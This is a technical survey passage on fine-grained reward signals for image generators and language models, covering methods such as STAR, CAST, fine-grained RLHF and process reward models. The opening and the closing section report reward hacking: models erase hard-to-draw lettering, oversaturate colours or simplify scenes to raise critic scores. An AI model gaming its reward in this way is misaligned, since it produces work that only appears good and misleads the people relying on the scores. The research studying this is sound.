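Direct fine-tuning sometimes games the reward by removing whatever is hard to draw. In one example, the original model produced a coffee mug with garbled lettering, and the fine-tuned model produced one with no lettering. Focus-N-Fix penalizes such changes outside the mask but not inside it, where a blank mug would satisfy the constraint as well as correct lettering would.

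Staying close to the original image also rules out some repairs. Faults of style or composition aren't confined to a region that can be masked, and a missing object may need space in a part of the image that the method tries to preserve. Xing and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning without a mask for global qualities like style and composition, then using Focus-N-Fix for the local flaws.

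## Can one overall score be shared out over the regions of an image?

The critics that find defects were trained on thousands of images on which people had marked the flaws. A cheaper approach uses a critic that gives one overall score and lets that score affect some parts of the image more than others. This localises the *credit*, meaning how strongly training reinforces or discourages the choices made at each place, but not the critic's judgement.

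If $A$ is the image's advantage and $w(u)$ is a weight for location $u$, the advantage at that location becomes $w(u)A$. The weights are never negative, so every location keeps the sign of the overall advantage. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods are limited because they can't reward or penalise a region independently of the others. A critic that judges regions, like the one behind BoxFlow-GRPO, can give a hand a negative advantage and the face above it a positive one. ImageDoctor's released code can't do this, because it uses the defect map only as a set of weights.

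### Weights from the generator's attention

Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, take the weights from the generator itself. As the generator makes an image, a mechanism called *attention* lets each place in the latent draw on the words of the prompt, and the attention weights measure how heavily it draws on each word. At every generation step $t$, STAR reads these weights from six middle layers of the network, keeps the largest value for each place and word, and averages over the relevant words. This gives a heatmap $H_t(u)$, which STAR rescales:

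$$C_t(u) = 1 + (\lambda - 1)\,\frac{H_t(u) - \min H_t}{\max H_t - \min H_t}$$

The advantage at $u$ is then $A\,C_t(u)$. The weight is 1 where attention is lowest and $\lambda$ where it is highest. Because the generator already computes attention, the method adds less than 2% to training time.

STAR's method for choosing the relevant words is crude. Shen and colleagues' main test is GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks objects, counts, colours and positions. For GenEval prompts, STAR removes an opening such as "a photo of" and treats the rest as one phrase. The heatmap can therefore separate objects from the background, but not one object from another. In an experiment with a different reward, building a map for each component of the prompt and combining the maps did no better.

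With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator, Flow-GRPO scores 0.95 on GenEval and STAR scores 0.976. The largest improvement is in giving each object its own attributes (from 0.86 to 0.94). Shen and colleagues report no spread for these figures. Their weights never fall below 1, so the map both redistributes the update and strengthens it overall relative to the KL penalty. A run with uniformly larger advantages would separate these effects, but they don't report one.

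### Weights from the reward's gradient

SGA-Flow-GRPO takes its map from a critic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues calculate the size of the reward's gradient at each location, $G(u)$, and then turn the map upside down, so that locations with large gradients get less credit. They do this because they had found the largest gradients mostly in regions irrelevant to the prompt. The weight is

$$S(u) = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{G(u) - \text{median}(G)}{\tau\,\text{MAD}(G)}\right)$$

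The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median, so a few extreme gradients barely affect it. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the map separates regions. The advantage at $u$ is $A\,S(u)$.

With the $\tau$ of 0.1 that Yang, Zhang and colleagues prefer, the map comes close to an on-off mask, although they present it as a smooth alternative to cutting out objects. A location one MAD below the median has a weight of 0.99995, and one MAD above it the weight is 0.00005. By definition, half of all locations are at least that far from the median. Averaging the weights within each patch softens the contrast somewhat. Of the four temperatures they tried, 0.1 was the smoothest and gave the best scores, so a smoother map might do better.

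The map may also come from a different critic than the score. GenEval's checks have no useful gradient, so PickScore and ImageReward, two models of human preference, supply the gradient. In the main experiment, GenEval alone determined the advantages. The map then shows where those two models are sensitive, while the score depends on, for example, whether a book is blue.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps with this method, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. Again, no spread is reported. Most of the speedup came from computing a separate probability ratio for each location, so that the clipping rule acts locally. Adding the gradient map to this hardly affected the speed but raised the test scores somewhat.

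Both papers used GenEval as the training reward as well as the test, so neither result comes from a held-out metric. They also report different scores for Flow-GRPO, 0.95 and 0.92, and that difference is as large as the gains.

### A score for each claim in the prompt

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) starts from the problem that PickScore, a single overall score, is nearly the same for most images from recent generators. When Yu and Lu compared pairs of images made for the same prompt, PickScore and a claim-by-claim check gave the same ranking only 53% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

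CAST therefore breaks the prompt into claims, such as "the cup is red". Yu and Lu build their training prompts from graphs of objects, attributes and relations, so each claim comes with a question and with the words that state it. Training then takes four steps:

1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt.
2. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answers the question for each claim. The score is the probability it assigns to the correct answer.
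3. CAST compares each claim's scores across the 16 images, which gives an advantage $\hat{A}_k$ for every claim $k$ in every image.
4. The vision-language model processes the image again, with the prompt supplied as if it were the model's own answer. The attention from the words of claim $k$ to each patch $p$ of the image, scaled to average 1, is the map $w_k(p)$.

The advantage at each patch is the sum over claims:

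$$M(p) = \sum_k \hat{A}_k\,w_k(p)$$

CAST limits the result to between −5 and 5. The critic judges every claim using the whole image, so it still doesn't judge regions directly. But claims for the same image can have advantages of opposite sign, and each claim has its own map, so different regions can also receive advantages of opposite sign.

Yu and Lu trained two strong open generators and compared CAST with a version of Flow-GRPO whose reward was the average of the same claim scores. They tested the models on GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, with scores out of 100.

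| Generator | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 83.16 ± 0.20 | 84.54 ± 0.11 | 85.95 ± 0.10 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 78.02 ± 0.56 | 79.59 ± 0.22 | 80.81 ± 0.23 |

On 50 hard prompts that Yu and Lu chose before training, CAST's gain over the untrained generator was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times for Qwen-Image-2512. The reported spreads are standard deviations over four sets of test images from the same trained generator, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The same model, Qwen3-VL, scored the images in both training and testing. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a separate test of overall quality, CAST beat Flow-GRPO by 0.7 points for FLUX.2-dev and 0.6 for Qwen-Image-2512.

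### A red cup and a book of the wrong colour

Suppose the prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a blue book. All four images in a group contain a cup and a book, but only some get the colours and positions right.

| Image | Cup is red | Book is blue | Cup is on the left | Claims satisfied | Overall advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | +1 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 | −1 |
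| 3 | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 | +1 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 | −1 |

In the first image, only the colour of the book is wrong. The image is still better than average, so plain GRPO reinforces everything in it, including the book.

With CAST, the first image has an advantage of +1 for the red cup, −1.73 for the blue book and +1.73 for the position. If the cup and the book each fill a quarter of the image, the map for each colour claim has a weight of 2.5 on its own object and 0.5 everywhere else, and the map for the position has 1.5 on both objects and 0.5 on the background. At the book, the weighted advantages sum to 0.5 × 1 − 2.5 × 1.73 + 1.5 × 1.73, or about −1.2. The table compares this with the other methods, taking $\lambda = 2$ for STAR and assuming that SGA-Flow-GRPO finds small gradients on both objects, as it is meant to.

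| Method | Advantage at the cup | At the book | At the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| STAR | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | about +1 | about +1 | about 0 |
| CAST | +4.2 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

STAR reinforces the wrongly coloured book twice as strongly as plain GRPO does, because the book is highly relevant to the prompt. STAR can't correct the book in this image, but a model trained with it can still learn the right colour over many groups, perhaps faster than with plain GRPO, because chance differences in the background count for less.

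If the gradient were large at the book because changing the colour there would raise the score, SGA-Flow-GRPO's inverted map would instead give the book little weight. That helps in this image, but in an image with a negative advantage it would keep the fault from being corrected, as ImageDoctor's released code does.

CAST assigns the correct signs only if the maps are correct. If the vision-language model attended to the cup when processing the words "blue book", the cup's advantage would fall to +0.8 and the book's would rise to +2.2, so training would reinforce the wrong colour more strongly than plain GRPO does.

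### Separate claims or separate places?

CAST makes two changes at once by scoring the claims separately and applying the scores to different parts of the image. Yu and Lu tested these changes on FLUX.2-dev with the same prompts and training budget.

| Advantage | Map | GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | None | 84.54 ± 0.11 | 52.73 ± 0.06 |
| One per image | Combined attention | 84.91 ± 0.16 | 53.06 ± 0.20 |
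| One per claim | None | 85.12 ± 0.14 | 52.98 ± 0.18 |
| One per claim | Maps swapped between claims | 85.00 ± 0.15 | 52.89 ± 0.22 |
| One per claim | Each claim's own map | 85.95 ± 0.10 | 53.44 ± 0.29 |

The second row is the closest test of the idea behind STAR, although the attention comes from a vision-language model rather than the generator. Sharing out one score by attention added 0.37 points on GenEval 2. Scoring the claims separately added 0.58 points without any map, even though the claims' advantages then add up to a single number for the whole image. Separate scoring probably helped because CAST scales each claim's scores by their own spread, so a claim whose scores vary little across the group still counts.

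The two changes together added 1.41 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. In the row with swapped maps, the maps still highlight things that the prompt mentions, but each claim's advantage goes to the wrong ones, and the benefit of having maps disappears. So most of the value of CAST's maps comes from matching each verdict to its region, and emphasising relevant regions isn't enough to explain its result. The differences on Qwen-Image-Bench mostly point the same way but are smaller, relative to the spreads, than those on GenEval 2.

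### Does the map find the fault?

All three methods assume that credit or blame belongs where a word is active or where the score is sensitive. This is plausible if a book is the wrong colour, but it fails if the book is missing. CAST scales every map to average 1, so it must still apply the penalty somewhere, perhaps to the cup or the bare table. STAR likewise always gives its highest weight to some location. If the prompt asks for three cups and the image has four, attention to "cups" may cover all four, though any three of them would be fine.

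The swapped maps are the best check in these papers, but they only test whether a map belongs to its claim, not whether it covers the fault. Shen and colleagues compare attention from different layers and find that the middle layers do nearly as well as all the layers together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues show example maps and vary the temperature. Neither paper reports training with a random or mismatched map, which would show whether the location mattered.

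A more direct test would compare the maps with faults that people have marked, and datasets for this exist. Liang and colleagues did this and found that CLIP's gradient map was almost unrelated to the misalignments people had marked. Inverting such a map wouldn't help, because it would be just as unrelated to the faults.

Credit assigned to the steps of generation is easier to check. TreeGRPO, one of the methods in Liu, He and Li's survey, makes several images from the same half-finished one, so differences between their scores must come from choices made after that point. The equivalent for regions would be to redraw only the book and measure how much the score changed. None of the three methods does this, so their maps are still guesses about which regions were responsible for the score.

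CAST's maps may also be wrong for the steps it trains on. It takes them from the finished image but trains on two consecutive early steps, when the layout is still forming. A patch that ends up inside the book may not have been part of a book at those steps. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to regional credit in general. STAR avoids the problem by making a new map at every step.

### What a critic that judges regions adds

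Methods that score each region directly face some of the same problems. For SpatialFlow-GRPO, an image-editing method, Yang, Long and colleagues trained a critic that draws a box around each edited region and scores it. On the benchmark GEdit-Bench, the editor OmniGen2 started at 6.42. Flow-GRPO with the critic's overall score added 0.57, while using only the regional advantages added 0.50. The gain reached 0.87 when they mixed regional and overall advantages, introduced the regional ones gradually and limited the influence of large regions. They suggest that training on regional scores alone amplifies local noise and neglects the composition.

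Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing when they trained Qwen-Image-2512 to write text in images. Their critic, TextDART, locates each piece of text and grades its spelling and letter shapes. The table gives the edit distance between the requested and generated text on OneIG-Bench (lower is better).

| Advantage | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Overall only | 18.82 | 10.48 |
| Regional only | 17.26 | 9.43 |
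| Overall at first, then increasingly regional | 13.44 | 8.56 |

When they instead averaged the regional scores into one number for each image, the distances were 19.41 and 11.43, slightly worse than with a single score for all the text, though other measures improved for English. The critic still scored each word, but most of the benefit appeared only when training applied those scores to the words themselves.

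## How do fine-grained rewards for language models work, and how do they compare?

A long answer from a language model can be accurate except for one sentence, just as an image can be good except for one hand. Language models write one token at a time, and in ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers gives the generator a single score at the last token. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced that score with several, each for one kind of error in one part of the answer.

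### A critic for each kind of error

In Wu and colleagues' main task, a language model answered a question in a short paragraph, using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators marked the errors in about 3,350 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but usually agreed on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore used these larger units and trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

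| Error | Unit judged | Reward | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, ending at a comma or semicolon | +1 or −1 | 83% |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score with no fixed scale | 85% |

Each reward goes to the last token of the unit it judges:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

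Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $k$ indexes the $K$ reward models, and $j$ indexes the $L_k$ units that model $k$ scores. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the model's score for unit $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The term $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 if $t$ is the last token of unit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The final term, a KL penalty, lowers the reward when the generator gives the token $a_t$ chosen after the text $s_t$ a higher probability than the original model did.

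In the paper's example, a model is asked whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The first sentence of its answer, that water takes longer to boil there, is false, but the second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Both sentences are relevant, so the reward at the end of the first is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The answer is also complete, so the reward at the end of the second is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1.

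The reward for a sentence has to be passed back to earlier tokens, because the last token usually isn't the one that made the sentence false. Wu and colleagues used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), in which an auxiliary network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts that the first sentence will earn +0.5, and the sentence falls short of that by 0.7. The last token gets the full −0.7, and each earlier token gets 0.95 times as much as the one after it, so a token ten places back gets about −0.42. Prediction errors in the second sentence also affect tokens in the first, but only weakly.

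### Same total reward, different placement

A simpler experiment comes closer to isolating the value of local rewards. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue provocative sentences without becoming toxic. The critic was Perspective, a frozen classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. In one version, the generator's reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, the reward for each sentence was the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterwards.

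If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the second sentence earns −0.5 and the third +0.1. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. This total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The same critic produces both rewards, but the sentence-level version splits the total among the sentences.

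| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi (steers the choice of words) | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts (steers the choice of words) | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text. Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the single reward, and kept the text almost as fluent as before. It also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps.

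The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wu and colleagues tuned the KL penalty separately for each version. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, and no people judged the results. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so each had few sentences to tell apart.

### What people thought of the longer answers

For question answering, Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. They compared their method with ordinary RLHF, using preferences from the same annotators. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

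Annotators then judged the results on 200 test questions. Fine-grained training produced fewer factual errors than either ordinary RLHF or the starting model. It barely reduced irrelevance and repetition, which ordinary RLHF made worse. The table compares fine-grained training directly with ordinary RLHF.

| Judgement | Fine-grained better | Tie | Ordinary RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
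| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The difference in overall quality amounts to 12 of the 200 questions, which could easily be chance. Still, ordinary RLHF didn't come out ahead, even though it trained directly on judgements of overall quality.

Location may not explain all of the improvement. The preference model chose the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the completeness model did so 70.9% of the time. Annotators also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better, so the fine-grained critics may have helped partly because people had answered clearer questions. Giving the sum of all three critics' scores at the end of the answer would separate this effect from that of location. The critics also made many mistakes. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but about 68% of the sentences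 in its training data had no error, so a model that never flagged anything would be right about 68% of the time on similar data.

### Changing the weights

Separate critics also let the developer choose between qualities. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
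|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

A high weight favours short, direct answers. With a low weight, the generator copies more from the passages, which makes the answers more complete and more factual but adds material that nobody asked for. (The last three columns come from the critics themselves.)

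Removing a reward had a stronger effect. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.74, because the generator copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly and invented facts. SMARLI, an image generator that follows a layout, behaved similarly when its rewards changed. In both cases, each reward limited the damage that training on the others alone would have done.

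Wu and colleagues asked whether a language model could supply such feedback in place of people. By 2025, language models commonly did so. *Sailing by the Stars*, Xiaobao Wu's 2025 survey of reward models, reports that critics that give written criticism have become more popular, partly because they provide finer-grained supervision. In mathematics, though, most work on local rewards has scored individual reasoning steps.

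### Scoring each step of a solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores the finished solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared them on MATH, a collection of difficult school competition problems. The generator, based on GPT-4, wrote one step per line. People labelled the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. If a solution correctly reaches $5x = 6x - 14$ and then concludes that $x = 7$, the earlier steps are positive and the last is negative.

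The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer, because it could learn the most from them.

The process reward model predicts a label at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the steps were correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. (Taking the lowest step score instead of the product worked about as well.)

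They didn't use the scores to train the generator. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the one with the highest score, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, picking from 100 solutions gave these results:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
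| Process reward model | 72.9% |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large process reward model instead of human labellers, and trained the small reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels still gave much better results. This was partly because checking only the final answer labels a solution as correct even if it got there by faulty reasoning. But step labels also did better than outcome labels that took the reasoning into account.

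Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to easier credit assignment. A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. If 95% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong gives only $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits of information. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning which step it is in gives another $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

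### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated them from final answers. For each step, a language model writes $N$ continuations of the solution from that point, and a program checks the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ against the correct one, $a^*$. A *soft* label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a *hard* label is 1 if any of them does:

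$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations, so three successes would give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. They trained their reward model on hard labels, which were more convenient.

These labels measure whether a step leaves the problem solvable for a particular model, not whether the step is correct. A faulty step can get a 1 if a later line repairs the error, and a sound step can get a 0 if the rest of the problem is hard. For example, if each of the eight continuations has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time ($0.9^8$).

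Wang, Li and colleagues used their reward model to choose among solutions and to train generators with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. The table shows the percentage of problems that the trained generators solved at the first attempt. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
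| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Outcome reward model | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Process reward model | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards improved every result by a further 0.8 to 2.4 points. All the labels came from final answers, so the improvement required extra computing time but no human labour. However, the outcome scores in this comparison also came from a learned reward model, which can be wrong. Because the problems had known answers, a program could have checked each solution directly, which is now the main alternative.

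### Step rewards and checkable answers

DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, was trained with rewards from simple rules that check the answer and its format. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between such checks and step rewards. A reliable check is hard to game but doesn't show which steps helped. A process reward model scores each step, but it is a learned model and can be biased or gamed.

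*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the direct comparisons and finds that process reward models are often better than outcome rewards for choosing among solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear when the generator trains on their scores, and outcome rewards sometimes do better. The two best-known experiments fit this pattern, since Lightman and colleagues only selected solutions, and Wang, Li and colleagues never used a direct check as the training reward. Process reward models also tend to transfer poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they do badly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and worse than general language models that are simply told to criticise each step.

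One recent experiment strongly favours step rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems when trained with step rewards and 53.8% when trained with final-answer rewards. Mixing the two gave 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3% with step-reward weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The last result is lower than with final-answer rewards alone, which the researchers attribute to conflicting signals. They give only one figure per setting, so the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs.

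Their unusual step reward is the share of steps whose result matches a calculation in a reference solution. It needs no learned critic, but it does need a worked solution to every problem. Each step is checked separately, but the model receives a single reward for the whole solution. In the paper's table, which covers 45 test problems, 22% of the solutions from the model rewarded for steps were logically sound, against 40% for the model rewarded for answers. This points against the abstract's claim that step rewards made the reasoning more valid.

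Most recent work tries to combine the two signals. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the step scores of solutions that reach a wrong answer, to keep fluent but mistaken reasoning from earning a high reward when the critic scores it too highly. It then uses the step scores to compare solutions. According to its ablations, the gains come from this correction and from giving inconsistent step scores less weight.

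Other methods train the step-level critic using only labels for whether the final answer is correct. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME derives step rewards from these labels and keeps updating the critic on the generator's new solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to check solutions by writing out its reasoning, labelling every step and predicting whether the solution is correct. Only the correctness prediction earns a reward, but the step labels improve too, because checking the steps properly helps the model predict the outcome.

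### A discriminator that scores every word

All these critics learn from labels or answers, whereas a discriminator needs only real text. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca et al., 2019) uses a discriminator that scores each word, much as PatchGAN scores each patch of an image.

The main obstacle is that the gradient can't pass from the discriminator to the generator, because words can't change by small amounts the way pixels can. The generator assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and samples one. A tiny change in the probabilities usually doesn't change the sampled word, so the discriminator's score stays the same. A detector's count causes the same problem for images.

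Some text GANs avoid the draw by giving the discriminator the probabilities themselves. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes one that does this letter by letter. But in real text every letter is certain, so the discriminator can spot a fake by its blend of possible letters, whatever the text says. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their system, ScratchGAN, gives the generator a reward after every word:

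$$r_t = 2D(\hat{x}_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - 1$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text up to and including word $\hat{x}_t$ comes from a real sentence, so the reward runs from −1 to 1. The generator learns to maximise the current reward plus all later ones, with less weight on those further ahead. Rewarding every word matters most early in training, when whole sentences are so obviously fake that a single reward for each would give the generator almost no information. The first few words may still look real, so rewarding them separately is more informative.

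Earlier text GANs pretrained the generator to predict the next word of real sentences, then changed it only slightly during adversarial training. ScratchGAN skipped pretraining and started from random weights. On news sentences, it reached a distance of 0.015 from real text on a measure similar to FID, compared with 0.084 for an earlier design with per-word rewards, also without pretraining. None of ScratchGAN's 50 repeated runs collapsed.

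ScratchGAN didn't overtake ordinary training, though. Its perplexity on real news sentences was 154, against 42 for a similar network trained to predict the next word. Perplexity favours the second network, which was trained to lower it. On sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN did slightly better on the FID-like measure. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conclude that it gave up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. Its critic can reward global consistency while scoring single words because each score depends on everything before the word, whereas a PatchGAN score depends only on its own patch.

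They list per-word rewards among the essential ingredients, along with large batches and measures against overfitting in the discriminator. Their ablation doesn't test the rewards, because it starts from a design that already had them. Among the changes it tested, large batches gave the biggest improvement.

### Images and text side by side

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Patch, pixel, object or region | Token, part of a sentence, sentence or reasoning step |
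| Can a gradient pass from critic to output? | Yes, if the critic is differentiable | Not through the choice of a word |
| Order | Regions take shape together | Each token depends on the ones before it |
| Where local labels come from | People's clicks and boxes, label maps, detectors, cut-and-paste mixtures | People's marks, sampled continuations, reference solutions |
| How local scores combine | An average, or a separate advantage for each place | A reward at the end of each unit, or a product of step scores |
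| What local scores can miss | Composition, proportions, missing objects | Missing information, contradictions, valid steps that lead nowhere |

Text generators normally learn from critics through reinforcement learning, so they could get the full benefit of separate verdicts on different parts of an output, unlike image generators that learn by differentiating through a critic. The results on text are therefore a better guide to GRPO-based methods such as BoxFlow-GRPO than to PatchGAN and its successors.

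Both text and image generators need feedback on the whole output as well as its parts. Wu and colleagues scored completeness over the whole answer, because when an answer leaves something out, no sentence contains the error. Designers of object discriminators kept a discriminator for the whole image for a similar reason. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed what purely local measures can miss by building a simple model that chooses each word by looking only at the previous four. Its text was very poor, yet it scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, which checks whether runs of up to five words also occur in real text. Real sentences scored 20.73.

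Choosing units that people can agree on also makes sense for both text and images. This is easier for text, because punctuation already marks boundaries. Annotators agreed 83% of the time on the sentence parts in Wu and colleagues' training data, compared with about half the time if they had guessed at random, since about half the parts contained an error. For defects in images, people often disagreed even about whether there was anything to mark. Reasoning steps are less clear-cut than sentences, however. Liu, Xu and colleagues list defining a step among the difficulties of building process reward models, and Lightman and colleagues had to train their generator to put each step on its own line.

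The analogy between text and images is weakest on order. A mistake in the third step of a solution can spoil the fourth, but the fourth can't affect the third, so it's reasonable to stop labelling at the first error and to blame a bad sentence on the earlier words that led to it. An image has no first error because its parts can affect each other in either direction. A misplaced arm may have caused a malformed hand, or the arm may have taken shape around the hand. When BoxFlow-GRPO penalises the hand, it changes only the probability of the random choices made at that spot, even if the cause lies elsewhere.

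Sampling continuations also depends on order. Math-Shepherd keeps the text up to a given step and regenerates everything after it, but the regions of an image have no such order. Even if one redrew a single region, a critic would still have to judge each result, whereas Math-Shepherd only has to check whether the final answer matches the known one.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that a reward model judging an unfinished solution may overlook whether it is heading towards a correct answer. For example, every line of a proof can be correct while the proof gets no closer to its goal. Labels from continuations capture this progress because they estimate the chance of success, but they are a worse guide to whether a step is correct.

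Multiplying local scores suits proofs, since one false step can invalidate everything after it. It would suit images badly, because one bad patch doesn't make the rest of a picture worthless. Even if all 900 scores in a PatchGAN grid were 0.99, their product would also be only about 0.0001. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a ruined hand hardly changes the average.

The strongest recent methods for mathematics correct their step scores using a final answer that a program can check. In images, a program can check only a few qualities, such as the number of objects or the spelling on a sign, both of which *Flow-GRPO* rewarded. Even these checks rely on an object detector or text reader that can make mistakes. No such check exists for whether a hand looks right, so if a critic overrates malformed hands, nothing in the training signal corrects it.

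## How do image generators fool their critics?

Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained the same generator with several frozen critics and compared the images to see what a generator learns from an imperfect critic. The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that, like SMARLI, represents an image as tokens.

| Reward | What it measures | What the generator learned to produce |
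|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, with less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt requests | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned vision-language model thinks the image matches the prompt | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Unrealistic, saturated colours, but more balanced scores |

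Each of the three single-reward runs raised its own reward but worsened other qualities. Training on the detector or on ORM lowered the scores for human preference, beauty and image quality. Training on HPS lowered the detector and ORM scores, and its results began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Scores from three held-out judges (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run, so by this measure much of the gain in reward was gaming.

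The detector run shows that training a generator on a detector's score favours objects that are easy to detect over natural-looking scenes. The work on aerial photographs left this open because its generator never trained on such a score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion models trained on GenEval's automatic checks. Backgrounds became simpler or vanished, and the same structures recurred, sometimes very early in training. GenEval checks only the objects that a prompt names, so an empty background doesn't lower the score. Adding HPS to the reward brought back richer scenes and kept the requested objects.

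### Flaws that the critics missed

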